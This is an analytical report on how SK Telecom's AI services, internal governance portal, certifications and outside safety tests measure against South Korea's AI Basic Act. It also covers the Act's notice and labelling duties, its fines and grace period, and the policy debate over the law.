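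There is no comparable public evidence on whether A.'s terms of use mention generative AI, what notice its chat screen shows, or how it labels call summaries and audio files. It is also not known whether the restaurant-calling service will identify itself as AI. These gaps do not show that SK Telecom is breaking the law. Anyone who installs the app can check the terms and the chat screen, so an assessment of the company's compliance should start with them.

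### Investigations, fines and the grace period

As with high-impact AI, the ministry can investigate and issue orders under Article 40, and can fine an operator up to 30 million won under Article 43 for ignoring an order (Moon, in *The Basic AI Act*). As enacted, Article 43 also allows a fine for failing to give the advance notice, even if the ministry has not issued an order first.

The advance notice is therefore the more urgent legal duty. If A. had no notice at all, SK Telecom could be fined straight away. If the company gave the notice but left the logo off a downloaded image, the ministry would first have to order a correction, and the company could avoid the fine by complying.

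The grace period suspends investigations and fines in all but extreme cases, and it cannot end before 22 January 2027. A missing label on a restaurant call would be far from extreme. If A-dot All opens on 15 December as planned, it will be in public use for at least five weeks before a labelling mistake could realistically lead to a fine.

The grace period was still running on 29 October, when 박 described the state of the law without mentioning any investigation, order or fine. The ministry had not yet finalised two notices on how to carry out the Act's duties for high-impact and high-performance AI. The delay gives it a reason to extend the grace period for those duties, but a weaker reason to extend it for Article 31, because companies have had the transparency guidelines since January.

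## Internal controls, the AI Safety Institute and SK Telecom's views on regulation

During the grace period, the science ministry will investigate only extreme cases, so SK Telecom's own staff are the most likely to catch a missing label or a wrongly classified service. The company began organising for this in January 2024, before the Assembly passed the Act, when it announced plans for governance standards, a dedicated team and set procedures, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Forms Dedicated Team and Advisory Panel*.

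### Principles, code and portal

In March 2024 SK Telecom published its AI governance principles, called T.H.E. AI, short for "by Telco, for Humanity, with Ethics AI". Asia Business Daily's *Introduction and Discussion of SK Telecom's Proprietary AI Governance Principles* (2025) explains "Telco" as trust based on telecommunications technology, "Humanity" as diversity and human welfare, and "Ethics AI" as transparent, ethical decisions. Asia Business Daily's *SKT Presents 'Responsible AI' Code of Conduct* reports that in October 2024 the company turned the principles into a code of conduct, added it to its internal regulations and had all employees pledge to follow it.

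The code is a company rule that binds employees, but it is weak evidence of legal compliance. Both documents are older than the Act, and a team could follow them and still launch a service without the notice that Article 31 requires.

SK Telecom's AI Governance Portal, an internal website that opened in September 2025, comes closer to what the law requires. A developer who starts an AI project registers it there and answers a series of questions. According to DigitalToday, these include whether the AI handles customer data, whether people will use it in health care or finance, and whether it could generate deepfakes. The portal then assigns a risk rating and produces a checklist, which is longer for riskier projects.

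The first question mostly concerns privacy law. The second covers two fields in which a system may be high-impact, and the third relates to the Act's disclosure rule for realistic synthetic media.

People then review the project in two rounds. Asia Business Daily's *"Enhancing Trust in AI Services"... SK Telecom Launches 'AI Governance Portal'* describes a self-assessment by the business team, drawn from more than 60 items on reliability, diversity and inclusion, transparent decisions and ethical responsibility. The AI governance team and a "red team", which looks for weaknesses, then examine the service. They comment on technical defects, copyright and biased answers, and the red team can require improvements.

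If SK Telecom keeps these records, they are probably the best evidence it could offer that it checked in advance whether a service was high-impact AI. They could show who classified the service, when, and on what facts. But their value depends on the answers given by the team that wants to launch the service.

An honest answer about A-dot All can become outdated as the service adds functions. A developer could reasonably say that December's general chatbot is not a health service, but the same answer would be wrong for the health agent planned for later. SK Telecom says its reviews continue after launch, which should catch the change if the team has to answer the questions again for each new function. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out that neither the Act nor the draft decree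 said whether operators must repeat the check after a major update.

The current checklist and an example of a service that the reviewers delayed or rejected would help an outsider judge the portal. SK Telecom built the original checklist around T.H.E. AI and upgraded the portal's procedures when the Act took effect, but the press accounts do not list what it added. The checklist should cover hiring, eligibility for public benefits and labels on downloaded files. Asia Business Daily reports that the reviewers can require improvements, but not whether they can stop a launch.

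### The privacy officer's role

The governance team originally worked under Jung Jae-heon, then chief governance officer and now SK Telecom's chief executive. In December 2025 the company put its chief privacy officer, Cha Ho-beom, in charge of AI governance as well as privacy. When the Act took effect the following month, SK Telecom started a staff campaign called "Good AI" and gave employees a plain summary of the Act's main provisions and of their privacy duties, according to DigitalToday's *SKT launches Good AI internal campaign to share AI Framework Act details*.

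Combining the two jobs makes sense for a phone company. When A. summarises a call, for example, Article 31 protects the customer, but only privacy law protects the other person. One executive can now consider both protections.

The risk is that the company treats AI law as a branch of privacy law. An agent that helps run a waterworks might be high-impact even if it processes no personal data. A photorealistic landscape without a logo breaks the labelling rules but doesn't affect anyone's privacy. Cha is responsible for such cases, but the appointment doesn't establish whether the privacy office has the staff to handle them.

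### What the ISO certificate covers

In 2024 SK Telecom obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. SK Telecom says the certifiers examined its AI policy, how it assesses risks and impacts, how it handles ethics and regulation, and how transparent its management processes are.

The certificate is outside evidence that SK Telecom had working procedures, which an internal portal cannot provide. Some of these procedures, such as a risk management plan, resemble what the Act requires for high-impact AI. But an audit of a management system checks how a company makes decisions, not whether the decisions are right, so the certificate can't show that A. carries the right notice or that K2 gives safe answers. The 2024 audit also came before the Act's duties took effect.

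The original certificate covered AI services for customers. In October 2026 SK Telecom extended it to the management of AI agents that its own staff use, according to *SKT, AI에이전트도 통제...개발부터 폐기까지 관리 강화* (박, 2026). *SKT, 'AX 혁신 2.0' 본격화⋯"AI 활용 넘어 조직 성과로 만들 것"* (안, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 employees have built an agent and about 1,500 agents are in regular use. SK Telecom is preparing to evaluate agents and give them employee numbers. It has also developed Z.E.Z. (Zero Exposure Zone), a method that keeps sensitive data in a protected area and passes the AI only the processed results it needs.

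These controls are sensible because an agent with access to company systems can do damage that a chatbot cannot. But they do little to settle whether SK Telecom complies with the Act, because the newest part of the certificate covers AI used only for internal work, where the Act requires least of the company and its transparency duties do not apply.

### The first AI Governance Report

On 26 October 2026 SK Telecom announced its first AI Governance Report, which covers its principles, lines of responsibility and practice. The new material is mainly about agents. *일 잘하는 AI, 안심하고 맡길 수 있도록...SKT, 사내 에이전트까지 '국제인증'* (전, 2026) describes guidelines that apply one set of standards to an internal agent from development and testing through daily operation to retirement. For customer services, the company commits in the report to "privacy by design", meaning planners must deal with privacy risks before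 anyone builds the service.

Including retirement is useful because an agent that nobody uses any more may still have access to customer records, which a review that ended at launch would miss.

Neither press account gives results, such as how many services SK Telecom reviewed, how many it rated as high risk or what it changed. The accounts are therefore evidence of what the company tells its staff to do, but not of how demanding its reviews are.

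The other two carriers have comparable systems. LG Uplus involves its technology, security and legal departments in AI risk management. KT has its own principles and safety standards, and in September 2025 it released SafetyGuard, a tool that blocks harmful answers, on Hugging Face, where outsiders can try it. SK Telecom has not opened its portal to outsiders, but it has published K2, so anyone with enough computing power can test the model without asking the company.

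### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and Article 12 gives the institute its legal basis under the science ministry. Its tasks are to analyse AI risks, develop standards and techniques for safety evaluation, and cooperate with other countries.

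The Korean AI Safety Institute has no power to order or fine companies. At its opening, its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, an information security professor, said it would help Korean companies reduce risks "rather than working as a regulatory body". The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) reports the speech and the signing of the agreement that created the AI Safety Consortium.

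The 24 founding members included Naver, Kakao, KT and several leading universities. SK Telecom was listed through its AI Governance Task Force, which works on internal rules, rather than the group that trains A.X. The members signed a memorandum of understanding to work together on research, policymaking and AI safety evaluation. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Domestic and International Collaboration on AI Safety* describes small joint projects whose findings are meant to inform Korean and international discussions of safety norms. The institute also reports to the government and advises it on policy.

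These descriptions do not require members to submit a model for testing, publish the results or delay a release, and membership does not replace any duty under the Act. Membership gives SK Telecom a place in research that may shape later standards. This is a reasonable way to use a company's expertise, though it also lets companies help design tests they may later have to pass.

The institute does not mention a joint project with SK Telecom or an evaluation of an A.X model in its account of its collaborations, and no such evaluation appears to be public. Membership alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether K2 is safe.

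Kim said in 2024 that Korea would join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI systems answer the same question differently in different languages and cultural settings. This early plan of the institute would suit the A.X models well, since K2's developers emphasise its Korean. Comparing K2's refusals in Korean and English would give users information that general benchmarks do not provide.

### Other outside tests of A.X

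SK Telecom's top score on the National Information Society Agency's benchmark is little help in judging safety, because the published figure does not separate safety from other abilities.

About 100 evaluators tested models from several companies, including A.X K1, at the Global AI Red Team Challenge on 3 March 2026, held during MWC, the mobile industry's trade fair in Barcelona. The mobile operators' association GSMA ran the event with SelectStar, a Korean company that evaluates AI. The evaluators looked for discriminatory answers, information leaks and other possible misuse, and a panel of judges turned their findings into scores. SK Telecom's *SKT, 세계 무대서 국가대표 AI 모델 신뢰성 검증한다* (2026) describes this design.

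The organisers decided not to disclose the scores, the rankings or the number of participating companies. This may have encouraged companies to enter models they were unsure of, but the public knows only that K1 took part. A useful account would give the number of successful attacks, their severity and how many still worked after SK Telecom made changes.

SK Telecom said it would use the findings to improve its models. Discrimination was one of the evaluators' main targets in March, yet the company released K2 in July without a dedicated quantitative test for bias. It may have fixed individual faults that the evaluators found in K1, but without such a test, outsiders can't tell whether K2 discriminates less than K1.

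Korea University and Soongsil University may eventually provide a more open test. In August 2026 SK Telecom, Upstage, nine security companies and others applied to a government project to build a cybersecurity model. The partners plan to base it on SK Telecom's A.X K family and Upstage's Solar Open models. The two universities would independently evaluate its performance and safety, according to The Korea Times' *SKT assembles AI security team to build cyber defense model*.

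No finished model existed to evaluate at the time of the application. The universities are also partners in the consortium, so they would benefit if the project they were judging succeeded. Their work could still be honest and careful, especially if they published their methods and failures as well as a final score. Even then, the results would apply to a specialised model, and a tool that handles security alerts well might still give a pensioner bad advice about a prescription.

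For A-dot All, SK Telecom plans continuous red-teaming, real-time safety monitoring and guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers). *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"* (안, 2026) summarises an August column in which Yoo Kyung-sang, head of the company's in-house AI division, set out these plans. Although these controls are internal, they could catch problems in the running service that a one-day event with K1 could not.

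### What SK Telecom says about regulation

SK Telecom's executives have said more about how AI should work than about what the law should require. In the same column, Yoo argues that the public should judge "AI for everyone" by how many tasks it completes rather than how many conversations people have with it. Yoo also argues that the accuracy of a single answer matters less for an agent, because small errors build up as the agent plans, searches, uses tools and acts.

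For example, if an agent needs ten steps and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it completes the task only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Completed tasks would be a misleading measure of legal compliance, though, because a task counts as completed even if an AI voice books a table without telling the restaurant employee that it is an AI, or an agent makes a payment the customer did not mean to authorise.

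Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Protection Must Begin at the Service Planning Stage* reports that Cha, the privacy officer, raised that second problem in a lecture at Korea University in May 2026. Cha described agents that pay, send messages and book appointments without asking each time, and asked, "Does a single 'consent' apply to all future automated actions?" The question bears directly on the bill that would make companies set an agent's permissions in advance, but raising it does not mean that Cha supports the bill.

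In October 2025 Cha presented T.H.E. AI and the portal to Tim Engelhardt, a human rights officer at the UN human rights office, and other officials when they visited SK Telecom's headquarters. Cha said the company would work towards AI that fits the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these voluntary principles, companies should prevent and address harm to anyone their business affects, a wider group than the "users" in Article 31. A company that followed them would have good reason to tell the restaurant employee about the AI, even if the Act did not require it.

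The account of the meeting comes from SK Telecom and includes no assessment by the UN officials. It is evidence of what the company wants others to expect of it, and people can hold the company to those expectations.

None of these statements takes a position on the compute threshold, the labelling rules or the fines. Industry associations have been much more specific. The Federation of Korean Industries, for example, wants a narrower definition of generative AI and a wider exception for internal tools. SK Telecom might benefit from these changes, but that doesn't show that it supports them.

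### Too much regulation or too little

ITIF argues that the Act burdens companies without making them more accountable. It wants the Assembly to drop the compute threshold and the mandatory labels, and to replace the paperwork for high-impact AI with performance standards.

ITIF objects to the compute threshold because training compute measures the resources a developer used, not what the model does in the world, and because a developer can make a model far more capable with little extra training. A.X K2 supports this objection, since it beat K1 at difficult mathematics with less compute. But the threshold hardly burdens SK Telecom, whose models are far below it.

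ITIF argues against labels because people can remove them easily, foreign platforms will carry unlabelled material anyway, and labels do not address disinformation, intellectual property theft or harmful deepfakes. It would rely instead on voluntary standards for recording a file's origin, public education and laws against particular harms. This argument is persuasive about people who set out to deceive, but less so for SK Telecom's ordinary services. Nobody can remove a notice spoken at the start of a live phone call, and a label mostly helps people who have no wish to remove it, such as a customer rereading a call summary.

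The ITIF complaint that best fits SK Telecom is that companies may produce compliance files without improving their systems. SK Telecom has principles, a portal, a certificate and a report, but there is no published figure for how often an A.X service gives a dangerous or discriminatory answer. ITIF proposes that each ministry set measurable outcomes for its own field. It also proposes changing Article 12 to let the AI Safety Institute test systems already in use, track failures and publish its findings. The change to Article 12 would expose SK Telecom to more public scrutiny than it faces now, although ITIF presents its proposals as relief for business.

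The science ministry has kept the threshold and the labels but made them easier to comply with. Companies can use invisible marks on much of what users download, and the grace period on fines matches another of ITIF's recommendations. These measures address the complaint about cost but not the one about accountability, because companies that are spared fines do not have to publish test results in exchange.

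Korean civil society groups complain, by contrast, that the Act protects people too little. Suppose a recruitment firm offers employers a screening tool built on K2. The Act's advance notice goes to users, who in this case are probably the employers. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation but may never learn that an AI was involved. The firm has only a weak duty to assess the tool's effect on basic rights, and it would usually avoid a fine by obeying the ministry's first order.

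The government has accepted part of this criticism. January's amendment strengthened protection for vulnerable groups, and the presidential AI strategy council has called for changing the rules that put "users" ahead of the people AI affects. The ministry has also said it will investigate deaths and human rights violations even during the grace period. Such investigations would help after a serious and visible harm, but unfair screening is usually gradual and hard to see, and a single applicant cannot see the pattern. Someone would have to test the tool on many applications, which SK Telecom did not do for K2 and which the AI Safety Institute has no stated duty to do.
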